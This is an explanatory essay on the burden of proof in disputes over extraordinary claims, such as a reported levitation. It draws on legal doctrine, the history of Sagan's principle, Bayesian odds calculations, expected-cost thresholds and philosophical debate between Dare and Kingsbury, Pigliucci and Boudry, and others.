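# The Burden of Proof in Disputes over Extraordinary Claims, and Whether Established Science Can Settle Them

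## The question and the terms it needs

The burden of proof is the obligation to give evidence or argument for a position, where failing to do so counts against that position. The term comes from law, and philosophers, scientists and sceptics have borrowed it for disputes over claims that seem to conflict with established science, such as claims that telepathy happens, that a miracle took place or that the mind is immaterial. The parties often argue over who bears the burden before they have looked at any evidence. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, describe both sceptics and believers shifting it to the other side in "little more than a rhetorical move".

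Suppose a woman reports that at a prayer meeting she saw a man rise a metre from the floor and hang there for half a minute. A sceptic tells her this cannot have happened because physics rules it out. She replies that the sceptic has assumed the answer, because they disagree about whether bodies always behave as the physics books describe.

The woman and the sceptic have three disagreements. They disagree about whether the burden of proof falls on the woman, who reports the event, or on the sceptic, who has just declared it impossible. They probably disagree about how much proof would be enough, since nobody would question her word if she had reported that the man stood up. And they disagree about whether the reply from physics is circular. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For instance, the woman may well owe the proof, and the sceptic's argument may still be bad.

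### The burden of proof in law

The burden of proof exists because a court has to reach a decision even when the evidence leaves it in doubt. Lord Hoffmann explained how it works in *In re B (Children)* (2008), in which the House of Lords, then the highest court for English civil cases, considered how courts deciding on the care of children may treat unproved allegations. Where a legal rule requires proof of a fact, the judge or jury must decide whether it happened, and "there is no room for a finding that it might have happened". Hoffmann compared this to a system with only two values, 0 and 1. If the party carrying the burden fails to discharge it, the court enters 0 and treats the fact as not having happened, and if the party succeeds, the court enters 1.

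On this account, the burden matters only when doubt remains at the end. The court enters a 0 because it must either leave the children where they are or move them, not because it has discovered that the event never took place. Someone who merely wants to know whether a man levitated doesn't have to make such a decision and can answer "probably not" or "nobody knows". The legal rule about what follows from a failure of proof therefore does not carry over to science unchanged.

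The burden of proof determines who must prove a claim, and what lawyers call the standard of proof determines how much that party must prove. In an English civil case the standard is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, while in a criminal case the prosecution must make the jury sure. The party bringing the accusation normally carries the burden in both, even though the standards differ widely. In criminal cases the burden goes with the presumption of innocence. A presumption is a view that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. Pigliucci and Boudry say criminal courts presume innocence because they regard convicting an innocent person as much worse than letting a guilty one go.

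The judges in *In re B* refused to set a higher standard of proof for grave or unlikely allegations. Lady Hale held that the standard in care cases is the balance of probabilities however serious the allegation, and the UK Supreme Court has since treated this as settled law. An improbable event can still take more evidence to prove, because the court weighs its improbability in the circumstances of the case. English judges have illustrated this with an animal seen walking in Regent's Park in London. The test is "more likely than not" whether the animal is said to be an Alsatian or a lioness, but a glimpse at dusk may be enough to prove an Alsatian and will hardly be enough to prove a lioness. If the zoo in the park had just reported an escape, the same glimpse would go much further towards proving a lioness. So a sceptic can ask for far better evidence of a levitation than of a handshake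 while applying the same standard of proof to both.

Pigliucci and Boudry take a distinction between global and local burdens of proof from Henry Prakken, who studies legal argument. A global burden stays with one party for the whole dispute, while local burdens arise over single steps and pass back and forth. In a trial, the prosecution carries the global burden of proving guilt, but a defence lawyer who accuses a prosecution witness of bias has to support that accusation. In the levitation dispute, the woman may carry the global burden, but the sceptic takes on a local one by asserting that physics rules the event out.

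### Sagan's principle and where it came from

The best-known answer to how much proof is enough is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the saying famous in *Broca's Brain* (1979), and it is usually called Sagan's principle, though he did not invent it. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, points out that Sagan was writing about such things as levitation, astral projection and visits by alien spacecraft, and wanted people to investigate them. In the same passage, Sagan placed the burden of proof on those who make the proposals. He was therefore making separate demands about who must provide proof and how much they must provide, but people who quote only the famous sentence often use it as if it covered both.

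The idea is much older. The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in a 1748 essay on miracles that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021) lists versions beginning with Benjamin Bayly, who wrote in 1708 that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof". Many who repeated the idea were religious writers, who used it both to attack and to defend religious claims. Daniel Loxton collects examples in *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (Skepticblog, 2012). An author of 1824 used it against the Quakers, whose women prophets could work no miracles. Another, in 1895, used it in support of Christ, arguing that his miracles supplied the extraordinary proof. In 1911 a believer in spirit photography wrote "Extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence" and went on to offer the evidence.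 These writers all accepted the rule but disagreed about whether particular claimants had met it.

The modern wording owes most to Marcello Truzzi, an American sociologist who helped to found the organised sceptical movement. In a 1975 letter to *Parapsychology Review*, Truzzi compared a witness who says that two men shook hands last Saturday with one who says that two men floated in the air. Truzzi accepted that the first might be lying and the second telling the truth, but said that scientists will accept the handshake on less evidence, because the floating men "would demand a radical reconstruction of our view of nature". In *On the Extraordinary* (1978), Truzzi wrote, "An extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof", where "extraordinary" means roughly what current theory gives no reason to expect.

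Sagan's version, with "evidence" instead of "proof", had already appeared in the *Washington Post* in December 1977, according to *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, an American Dialect Society mailing list discussion. Sagan's *Broca's Brain* came out in 1979. Loxton's Skepticblog article dates it to 1974, which would put Sagan ahead of Truzzi, but O'Toole cites nothing from Sagan before 1977. Truzzi claimed to have derived the phrase from Hume and Laplace, and complained that Sagan had popularised it into "almost the war cry of some scoffers".

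The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace argued that the more extraordinary an event is, the greater "the need of its being supported by strong proofs", in the words of the English translation of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). His reason was that witnesses may deceive others or be mistaken themselves, and these explanations of a report become more probable as the event becomes less so. Laplace was therefore comparing two explanations of a report, that the event happened and that the witness was lying or mistaken. Popular accounts credit him with a sentence that makes the weight of evidence proportional to the strangeness of the claim, but that sentence is a psychologist's paraphrase from the end of the nineteenth century, and it omits his reason.

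But elsewhere in the book, discussing animal magnetism, the supposed force behind mesmerism, Laplace says it is "unphilosophical to deny the phenomena" merely because current knowledge cannot explain them. He recommends examining them more carefully the harder they are to accept. The woman in the levitation exchange could quote this passage in reply to a sceptic who quoted the earlier one.

### Weighing a claim with odds

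Laplace's comparison has an exact form in Bayes' theorem, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The prior odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial, before the new evidence comes in; the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Then:

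posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If 1 person in 100 has a disease, and a test for it is positive for 80 per cent of people with the disease and 4 per cent of people without it, then a positive result is 20 times as probable for a sick person as for a healthy one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 20. For someone picked at random, the prior odds of having the disease are 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 20 to 99, or about 1 to 5, so if that person tests positive, the chance that they are ill is only about 17 per cent.

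Counting people gives the same result. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 80 of them test positive; of the other 9,900, 396 also test positive. The test is rarely wrong about a healthy person, but there are so many healthy people that false positives outnumber true ones. A second positive result, from an independent test of the same quality, would multiply the odds by 20 again and bring them to 400 to 99, or about 4 to 1 in favour of the disease.

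Measured this way, the civil standard of proof is fixed at posterior odds better than 1 to 1, and an improbable claim starts further from it. The disease hypothesis needs a likelihood ratio above 99 to meet the standard. A single standard can therefore require very unequal amounts of evidence, as with the Alsatian and the lioness.

*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* applies the same calculation to a witness. An urn holds 999 black balls and 1 white one. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that it is white. The prior odds that it is white are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is 9, since the witness would announce white with probability 9/10 if the ball were white and 1/10 if it were black. The posterior odds are therefore 9 to 999, a probability of 9/1008, or under 1 per cent. With the same witness and a million balls, one of them white,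 the probability falls to 9 in 1,000,008. The calculation assumes that a witness lying about a black ball can only say "white"; if the witness could choose among many false answers, the figures would be quite different.

In both examples everyone can agree on the prior odds because they come from a count of patients or balls. The woman and the sceptic have no such count. Their prior odds depend on background knowledge, meaning what each of them takes as settled when judging a new claim, and they disagree about what is settled.

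### Begging the question

She objects that the sceptic's appeal to physics begs the question. In everyday English the phrase often just means "raises the question", but in philosophy an argument begs the question when it rests on a premise that the other side has no reason to accept unless it already accepts the conclusion. For example, if someone doubts that Tom is honest, replying that Tom must be honest because he says so begs the question, since only a person who already trusts Tom would take his word for it.

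The fault depends on the audience as well as on the argument, and Tom's friends might find nothing wrong with the reply. It also depends on what the sceptic means by "physics rules it out". If the sceptic means that the laws of nature never have exceptions, the woman has no reason to grant the premise, because she thinks she has watched an exception. If the sceptic means only that unsupported bodies have fallen in an enormous number of checked cases, she can accept that and still believe her own eyes. But this second premise supports only low prior odds, which further evidence can raise. It doesn't support the sceptic's claim that the thing was impossible.

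## Whether either side should carry a heavier burden

When the woman who reports the levitation and the sceptic who denies it argue over who bears the burden of proof, both assume that one of them bears more of it. Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that this assumption is usually mistaken. They quote a student textbook's claim that in all reasoning one person has the harder job and that, if that person fails, the alternative "remains the preferred one". On their definition, a person with a heavier burden is rationally required to give better evidence or arguments than an opponent. Whether anyone should carry a heavier burden depends on what the people involved are trying to achieve and whether unequal burdens help them do it.

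### Practices with another main aim than truth

In a formal debate, two teams argue opposite sides of a set topic and an adjudicator decides which argued better. The Auckland Debating Association tells adjudicators that they cannot penalise an error of fact or logic unless the other team points it out. This rule suits a contest in spotting and answering an opponent's errors, but it would be a bad rule for a committee trying to find out whether a claim is true.

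Criminal trials are a harder example, because most people expect a trial to establish what happened. Dare and Kingsbury point out that a judge can presume innocence without believing that the accused is innocent. The judge acts as if the accused were innocent and takes no view on the facts. Courts also exclude good evidence. Police in New Zealand found marijuana in the pocket of Chris Fowlie, the president of a group campaigning for marijuana law reform. The judge ruled the search illegal and dismissed the charge, adding that it would have made no difference if the evidence had proved the offence beyond reasonable doubt. A court concerned only with the truth could have admitted the evidence and recommended proceedings against the police.

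Lawyers sometimes reply that a contest between two partisan sides is a good way to reach the truth. Dare and Kingsbury answer that some famous cross-examiners built their reputations on discrediting truthful witnesses, and that advocates may withhold what their clients have admitted to them. Their answer supports the view that courts will give up some accuracy to protect rights, though truth still matters in court, since a court that convicted at random would protect nobody's rights.

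Dare and Kingsbury's third example is a safety check. Tim hires a handyman to clear his upstairs gutters. The handyman's ladder is too short, so Tim offers his own and says it is safe. Dare and Kingsbury put the burden of proof on Tim because trusting an unsafe ladder is a far worse mistake than rejecting a safe one: "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls". A common view also puts the burden on him, but because he made the claim. On Dare and Kingsbury's reasoning, the claim would need the same support if the handyman had made it.

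### Inquiry that aims at truth

Dare and Kingsbury argue that philosophers and scientists, who want to find out what is true, should normally share the burden equally. A defence lawyer who persuades a judge to exclude damning evidence may be doing the job well, but a philosopher who keeps quiet about a good argument against their own theory is doing philosophy badly, even if many colleagues do the same. Scientists likewise ought to investigate evidence that conflicts with their views and change those views if the evidence holds up. If they treat the accepted theory as a default, they hold it to a lower standard than its rivals.

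The woman and the sceptic therefore both owe reasons, as does anyone who makes a claim. A bystander who only asks the woman how she knows has made no claim and so owes no reasons.

Dare and Kingsbury allow exceptions where an unequal burden helps people reach the truth. Someone selling a car usually knows far more about it than the buyer, yet the traditional rule of "buyer beware" leaves the buyer to discover its faults. This gives the work to the person with a motive to find the faults rather than the one with a motive to hide them. Tax rules instead put the burden on the person who has the records. In most countries taxpayers must prove how much taxable income they have, and if they fail, the authority's own assessment stands. Both rules settle who should gather the evidence, but neither shows that one answer needs stronger evidence than the other.

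Orchestras offer another possible exception. They began holding auditions behind a screen because knowing a player's sex was distorting their judgement, and withholding that information helped them pick better musicians. Dare and Kingsbury accept this but reply that it does not support unequal burdens, which would mean discounting the evidence on one side of a question.

### New theories and work already done

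Dare and Kingsbury argue that both sides carry an equal burden. One objection is that scientists demand more from a new theory than from an accepted one, and seem right to do so. Dare and Kingsbury reply that defenders of the accepted theory have already done much of their work, and can point to the evidence that earlier researchers gathered. FutureLearn's *What is the Burden of Proof?*, a summary of their view for students, gives the example of someone who claims that apricot pips cure cancer. Cancer researchers needn't interrupt their work to answer this, because evidence already supports the consensus view. Dare and Kingsbury treat the consensus as shorthand for that evidence, not as additional evidence.

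In practice, equal burdens are hard to tell apart from a burden on the newcomer, since either way the person making the claim about apricot pips has to run the trials. But if neither side has good evidence, putting the burden on the newcomer leaves the accepted theory standing, while equal burdens leave the question open.

Giving an accepted theory a higher prior probability and holding its rival to a higher standard of proof can lead to different conclusions when the new evidence is strong. Suppose that earlier research has made an accepted theory 20 times as probable as its only rival, so that the rival's prior odds are 1 to 20. A new experiment then gives a result that is 60 times as probable if the rival is true as it is if the accepted theory is true. The posterior odds are 60 to 20, or 3 to 1 in the rival's favour, so anyone who holds both theories to the same standard will now think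 the rival probably true, at 75 per cent. But a scientist who refuses to abandon the accepted theory until the rival reaches 95 per cent will go on accepting a theory that has only a 25 per cent chance of being true. This scientist counts the earlier research twice, first in the prior odds and again in the higher standard for the rival. Dare and Kingsbury object to the same practice when they criticise assuming a theory true "till the evidence for some competing view becomes overwhelming".

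*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012), the fullest reply to Dare and Kingsbury, distinguishes two kinds of burden. The attitudinal burden is a requirement to have enough evidence for what one believes, and the dialectical burden is a requirement to produce that evidence in a discussion. Both an astronomer who mentions that the Earth is slightly flattened and anyone who denies it must have good grounds for their belief, but the astronomer normally needn't present them.

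Aijaz and colleagues agree with Dare and Kingsbury that where truth is the only aim, the requirement to possess evidence is always the same for both sides. Evidence that makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount, so neither side can face a stricter standard than the other. The requirement to produce evidence is still often unequal, because people have limited time. If someone alleges that the Crimean War was faked, the quickest way forward is to ask for their reasons, because they can dismiss any document produced against them as another fake. Aijaz and colleagues explain the burden on taxpayers filing a return in the same way, since taxpayers can show their records more easily than officials can reconstruct them.

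Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a heavier burden. Aijaz and colleagues measure a dialectical burden by the work it takes to meet it, and by that measure the newcomer's is heavier. Dare and Kingsbury look at the standard each side must meet, which is the same. But Aijaz and colleagues go further in holding that a usually reliable person who reports rain after a careless glance through the window may have no duty to defend the report until someone gives a reason to doubt it, even without good grounds for it. They also treat rules about who should speak first as rules of thumb. If an outrageous rumour is spreading fast, for instance, it may be better to rebut it at once than to wait for its source to offer evidence.

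The woman should expect to be asked for her evidence first because her claim is the improbable one. Even if her evidence is poor, the sceptic still needs reasons to believe that nobody levitated.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

The handyman's problem differs from a purely factual dispute because he has to decide whether to climb. Pigliucci and Boudry capture this difference by distinguishing evidential burdens from prudential ones. An evidential burden depends only on how probable the rival views are on shared background knowledge, which they would take from expert consensus. A prudential burden falls on one side because a mistake in its favour would be worse than a mistake the other way. If scientists ask whether a food additive is harmful merely because they want to know, the two mistakes are equally bad, but they may have very different consequences when a government has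 to decide whether to allow the additive.

Accepting a false claim is a false positive, or Type I error, and failing to accept a true one is a false negative, or Type II error. Pigliucci and Boudry match these terms to the wrong types when they introduce them, but use them correctly in their examples. With a smoke alarm, a false negative is worse, because people may burn to death if the alarm fails to sound during a fire, whereas an alarm set off by toast is a nuisance. Criminal courts take great care to avoid wrongful convictions, which are false positives.

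Expected costs, meaning average costs over many similar cases, show how much difference this should make. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of accepting it when it is false, and B the cost of rejecting it when it is true. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Someone who acts on the claim pays A only if it is false, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A. Someone who refuses to act on it pays B only if it is true, so the expected cost of refusing is p × B. Acting is cheaper when:

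(1 − p) × A < p × B

Adding p × A to both sides gives A < p × (A + B). Dividing by A + B gives the threshold:

p > A / (A + B)

*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) uses the same formula to find the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) applies it to a judge in a murder trial. If convicting an innocent defendant is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the judge should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

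When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which matches the civil standard of proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, this threshold also gives the lowest expected rate of mistaken decisions. That supports Dare and Kingsbury's view of inquiry, because a person who only wants to be right as often as possible, and has to choose between a claim and its denial, should accept whichever is more probable. The formula leaves out the benefits of correct decisions. Including them can move the threshold but doesn't change the method.

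Now suppose a fall from Tim's ladder would be a loss of 99 and a needless delay a loss of 1. The threshold is 99/(99 + 1), so the ladder must be at least 99 per cent likely to be safe before the handyman climbs it. If he thinks it 95 per cent likely to be safe, climbing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99, or 4.95, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.95. He should wait, even though he rightly believes the ladder is probably safe.

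If he wanted the same ladder only to reach a low shelf, and a fall would be no worse than a delay, the threshold would drop to 50 per cent and he could climb. The ladder would still be 95 per cent likely to be safe, because how far he could fall is not evidence of how strong the rungs are. To change that probability, he would have to inspect the ladder. Suppose a safe ladder always passes a certain test and an unsafe one passes it one time in ten. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the odds that the ladder is safe from 19 to 1 to 190 to 1, a probability of about 99.5 per cent, which is high enough for him to climb to the gutters.

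The precautionary principle puts a prudential burden on people who want to introduce something new. In Pigliucci and Boudry's version, if people suspect that a policy is harmful, those who think it harmless must show that it is harmless. The principle, which they call controversial, assumes that leaving things as they are is less damaging than a harmful change. They warn against applying it without asking how probable the harm is. In the dispute over whether mobile phones cause cancer, for example, the seriousness of cancer matters, but so does the initial plausibility that such weak radiation causes it. Someone who ignored the probabilities could block almost any new policy by imagining a disaster.

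The two sides may disagree about the consequences of being wrong. Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is safer to believe in God, assumes that wrongly disbelieving leads to eternal damnation. Pigliucci and Boudry reply that this assumption comes from a particular Christian theology, whose truth is the point in dispute.

A confidence threshold based on the consequences of error also matters only to people who have to act. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation*, point out that people in a critical discussion often want only to raise or lower their confidence in a claim, so it may not matter to them whether that confidence passes a particular level. The threshold would matter if the man from the prayer meeting offered to teach people to step off a roof, because even someone who thought levitation as likely as not should refuse to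 try it.

Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, argues that philosophers have no practical need for presumptions because, unlike courts, they can leave a question unanswered. Rhode also holds that philosophers must support or withdraw any assertion that someone questions. Rhode bases this requirement on the aim of persuasion rather than truth, since a writer who wants to persuade an opponent has to answer the opponent's doubts. Of 110 philosophy articles that Rhode classified, 95 per cent had that aim. So people can have reason to accept equal burdens even where truth isn't their main aim.

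Critics object that an opponent could then prevent anything from being established by questioning every answer. Rhode replies that few people are so persistent, and that failing to satisfy one of them does not oblige anyone to give up a belief. The sceptic can fail to convince the woman and still be justified in thinking that nobody levitated.

### The case of *Helicobacter pylori*

Dare and Kingsbury's main example of scientists getting the burden of proof wrong is the response to the discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s doctors accepted that excess acid caused ulcers and treated patients with a bland diet and antacids, later adding drugs that reduce acid. In 1983 two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began reporting a link between ulcers and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Marshall submitted a study in which every participant with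 a duodenal ulcer carried it. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected only eight of the 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting, including Marshall's.

In 1988 Marshall and Warren ran a double-blind trial comparing antibiotics with the standard treatment. Dare and Kingsbury say the trial clearly demonstrated the bacterium's role in ulcers, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics against the bacterium as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury conclude that doctors had treated the acid theory as a default and placed too heavy a burden on its rival.

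Dare and Kingsbury also report that Kimball Atwood, writing in the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004, argued that doctors' caution about treating ulcers with antibiotics was reasonable because ulcers were not especially dangerous and several weeks of strong acid-reducing drugs healed about 95 per cent of them with few side effects. The antibiotics first proposed did have side effects, some of which resembled ulcer symptoms. Dare and Kingsbury accept that, if Atwood is right, the dispute was partly about safety and doctors may have been entitled to demand more evidence for the new treatment.

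Atwood's argument concerns what doctors should have prescribed. A doctor in 1988 could have thought that the bacterium probably caused ulcers and still have waited for safer antibiotics. The official endorsement in 1994 was about treatment, so the six years between the trial and that statement are poor evidence of how long doctors doubted the theory itself. The rejection of Marshall's study in 1983 is different, because hearing a talk would have put no patient at risk. But conference organisers can turn down a talk for many reasons, so one rejection is weak evidence that they held the bacterial theory to a stricter standard than the acid theory.

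## Rules for assigning the burden, and how they fail

People who say an opponent has the burden of proof usually have a rule in mind. Four are common: the burden lies on whoever asserts something, on whoever makes the positive claim, on whoever challenges accepted opinion, or on whoever holds the less probable view. Even if Dare and Kingsbury are right that inquirers must normally give equally good reasons, such a rule could still settle who should produce evidence first. In the levitation dispute, all four rules put the burden on the woman, since she asserts something, says that an event took place, contradicts general opinion and has the less probable story. In other disputes the rules conflict, and each puts the burden on the wrong side in some cases.

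### Whoever asserts

Putting the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim prevents people from asserting whatever they like and leaving others to refute it. Gibbons and Kingsbury (2024), in *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, imagine a manufacturer who says that a pesticide is safe because nobody has evidence that it isn't. This is an argument from ignorance, which treats the lack of proof against a claim as proof of the claim. By the same reasoning, one could conclude that half the people in a classroom are extraterrestrials posing as humans, since nobody can prove otherwise.

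But someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct has also asserted something, and as Aijaz and colleagues point out, listeners shouldn't normally ask for evidence of it. A listener who disagrees owes an explanation instead. Since that listener is asserting that some dinosaurs survive, the rule puts a burden on both sides. It picks out one side only when the other merely asks or doubts.

### Whoever makes the positive claim

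A narrower rule exempts people who deny something. The usual reason is that nobody can prove a negative, so it would be unfair to ask. The French rationalist Yves Galifret claimed this exemption against a clairvoyant, the Magus Dessuart, in one of the television debates that *Burden Of Proof* (1998) analyses. Galifret said that he had nothing to prove, that he considered the king naked, and that he expected someone to show him otherwise.

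His example is a problem for the rule, because the positive sentence "The king is naked" means the same as the negative sentence "The king has no clothes on". Pigliucci and Boudry point out that elementary logic allows any claim to be rephrased this way. "There is a ghost in the house" is equivalent to "It is not true that everything in the house is something other than a ghost" (in symbols, with G for "is a ghost", ∃x Gx is equivalent to ¬∀x ¬Gx). Likewise, the negative claim "There are no ghosts" is equivalent to the positive claim "Everything is something other than a ghost".

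Pigliucci and Boudry admit that anyone who used such rewriting to escape a burden would be playing with words. Saying that a thing exists does differ from saying that nothing of the kind exists, because one ghost would prove the first claim, whereas proving the second by observation means searching everywhere a ghost could be. But the difficulty comes from the size of the search, and some searches are short. Pigliucci and Boudry could prove that they don't have a million dollars in their pockets by emptying them. Anyone can prove that there is no prime number between 24 and 28 by factoring 25, 26 and 27. "All ravens are black" contains no negative, but nobody can check every raven.

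Proving that no alien spacecraft ever visits the Earth would mean constantly watching the planet's whole surface. Pigliucci and Boudry think a sceptic can dismiss a demand for such proof as a debating trick. The sceptic can have good reason to think there are no visits without it.

Their counterexample to the rule is Holocaust denial. Historians say the Nazis used Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide, to kill people in their camps, and deniers say they did not. The historians make the positive claim, yet the deniers carry the burden, because historians have already established what happened. If the rule were right, historians would have to prove the killings again whenever somebody denied them.

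### Whoever challenges accepted opinion

Richard Whately, an Anglican archbishop and logician, gave the classic statement of the rule favouring accepted opinion in *Elements of Rhetoric* (fifth edition, 1836). He called a presumption a "pre-occupation of the ground" and denied that it made a view probable. The law, for example, lets people keep what they possess without first deciding whether they are likely to be the rightful owners.

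Whately compared the side with the presumption to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to hold it against any attack but may lose if they forget their advantage and fight in the open. Likewise, someone who faces a wholly unsupported accusation should deny it and challenge the accuser to prove it. If the accused instead collects every scrap of evidence of innocence, that evidence may look thin and even arouse suspicion.

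According to Whately, there is a presumption in favour of existing institutions, because change is not good in itself, and against any opinion that contradicts the prevailing one, because people can't be expected to give up a belief without some reason. For Whately, the presumption determines who has to speak next. It lets a sceptic decline to change their mind, but not conclude that the woman's story is false.

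Accepted opinion also changes. Gibbons and Kingsbury note that Copernicus had the burden when he said that the Earth goes round the sun, but that anyone who says the reverse now has it. Whately reasoned similarly that Jesus had to give people a reason to believe him, but that once Christianity was established, those who denied its divine origin had to suggest a conceivable way it could have arisen without supernatural help. Walker objects in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof* that Whately's system is arbitrary and served to justify his own religious beliefs.

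Whately allowed that the presumption can differ from person to person. In a dispute between an Anglican and a Presbyterian, each has a presumption in favour of their own church. He also allowed that one presumption can cancel another. A person who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is needed.

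There are so many presumptions that most people can find one that suits them. The physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff, who did experiments on psychic abilities, wrote in 1977 that in an age of "gravitational waves and quantum interconnections" sceptics had to prove such abilities impossible. The Church told Galileo that the traditional reading of the Bible stood until someone established the contrary. Galileo answered that those who thought a physical claim false should show that nobody had proved it, since people who reject an argument find its flaws more easily than people who accept it. *Burden Of Proof* gives both examples, and adds that the rule favours rationalists before a general television audience but would probably favour their opponents before astrologers.

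### Whoever holds the less probable view

Pigliucci and Boudry want to replace the popular rules with an evidential burden, which falls on the less probable view. This rule explains why people who deny that dinosaurs are extinct or that the Holocaust happened owe reasons. It also explains why accepted opinion often deserves its advantage when experts have tested it, but not when it is merely popular.

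The rule works only if the parties can agree on the probabilities. Pigliucci and Boudry describe a ufologist who has read so many reports of sightings and abductions that he considers aliens the most likely cause of any unexplained light. If each person's own probabilities counted, he could assign the burden to everyone else, so Pigliucci and Boudry rely on expert consensus. Ufologists might call themselves the relevant experts, and Pigliucci and Boudry reply that ufologists have not yet convinced other scientists of their expertise. This reply is reasonable, but it won't persuade someone who thinks scientists have ignored good evidence, since that person disputes the consensus itself.

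People also read too much into the rule. Suppose the evidence makes it 60 per cent probable that a moving light in the sky was an aircraft and 40 per cent probable that it was a satellite. The rule puts the burden on the person who claims it was a satellite. If that person has no more evidence to offer, the probabilities stay the same, and anyone who concludes that the light was an aircraft will be wrong in four such cases out of ten. The less probable view needs more additional evidence to be established, but the lack of that evidence doesn't establish the other view.

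The rule that the less probable claim carries the burden fails in law. Even when a defendant caught with the stolen goods is more likely guilty than not, the prosecution still has to prove guilt. Pigliucci and Boudry handle such cases with their prudential burden, so they need two rules and a way of telling which applies. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) argues more pessimistically in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy* that rules based on form, degree of belief and consequences all fail on close inspection, and that without a working rule philosophers may be unable to resolve many of their most important questions.

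### How burdens move

Prakken's local burdens can pass back and forth while the global burden does not move. Suppose the woman supports her report of the levitation with the testimony of a friend who, she says, stood beside her. The sceptic asserts that the friend had already gone home. This is a new claim, so the sceptic has the local burden of supporting it, and produces a bus ticket that the friend bought ten minutes before the man is supposed to have risen. The woman answers that somebody else used the ticket. She now has a local burden, but nothing to support her answer.

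The woman has had the global burden throughout, and losing the dispute about the friend leaves her with only her own testimony. The sceptic has proved only that the friend went home. If the ticket had turned out to be from another day, the friend's testimony would have stood, but the woman would still have had to persuade the sceptic that two witnesses were enough.

Aijaz and colleagues distinguish two burdens, and only the burden to produce evidence can move in this way. Whether or not the sceptic asked, the woman needed grounds for thinking that somebody else used the ticket.

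Pigliucci and Boudry apply the distinction between global and local burdens to climate change. Scientists at first had the global burden of showing that human activity was warming the planet. They met it, and Pigliucci and Boudry say it has now passed to those who disagree. This seems to contradict their statement that a global burden stays fixed throughout a discussion, unless anyone who reopens the question today is starting a new discussion, in which the evidence from the old one counts as background knowledge. Critics who say there that scientists invented the consensus to protect their funding take on a local burden of showing that they did.

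### When absence of evidence counts

Defenders of disputed claims often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Pigliucci and Boudry answer that whether missing evidence counts against a claim depends on how probable the evidence would have been if the claim were true. Fossils form only in rare conditions, so palaeontologists don't expect to find one of every intermediate species, and gaps in the record count for little against evolution. But if large spacecraft had been visiting the Earth for decades, somebody should by now have physical traces or a clear film of one.

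The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how much a failed search should count. If a search never reports a thing that isn't there, the probability of finding nothing when the claim is false is 1, so the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is the probability that the search would miss the thing if it were there. Finding nothing therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.1 if the search would find the thing 90 per cent of the time, and by 0.95 if it would find it only 5 per cent of the time.

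Suppose a camera covered the whole hall during the prayer meeting and had a 90 per cent chance of catching a levitation. The film shows nobody leaving the floor. If the woman began at 9 to 1 in favour of the levitation, or 90 per cent, her odds should fall to 0.9 to 1, or about 47 per cent. A sceptic who began at 1 to 1,000 should move to 1 to 10,000. They still disagree, but both should have cut their odds by a factor of ten. If the camera had followed the singers and had only a 5 per cent chance of catching the man, the woman's confidence should fall only from 90 to about 89.5 per cent.

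Weak searches can add up. If twenty independent searches each had a 5 per cent chance of finding the thing if it existed, and all of them failed, the odds that it exists would be multiplied by 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 0.36. The searches have to be independent, though, because twenty cameras that all followed the singers would hardly be better than one.

The woman might reply that a levitating body leaves no image on film. This excuses the missing evidence only to the extent that the explanation was probable before anyone saw the film. If a real levitation had a 10 per cent chance of leaving no image, and otherwise the camera would miss it 10 per cent of the time, the film would show nothing with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19. The odds of her claim would then fall to 0.19 of what they were, instead of 0.1. For the excuse to remove most of the film's weight as evidence, she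 would need independent reasons to think it likely. Pigliucci and Boudry ask the same of ufologists, many of whom explain the lack of good evidence by a cover-up.

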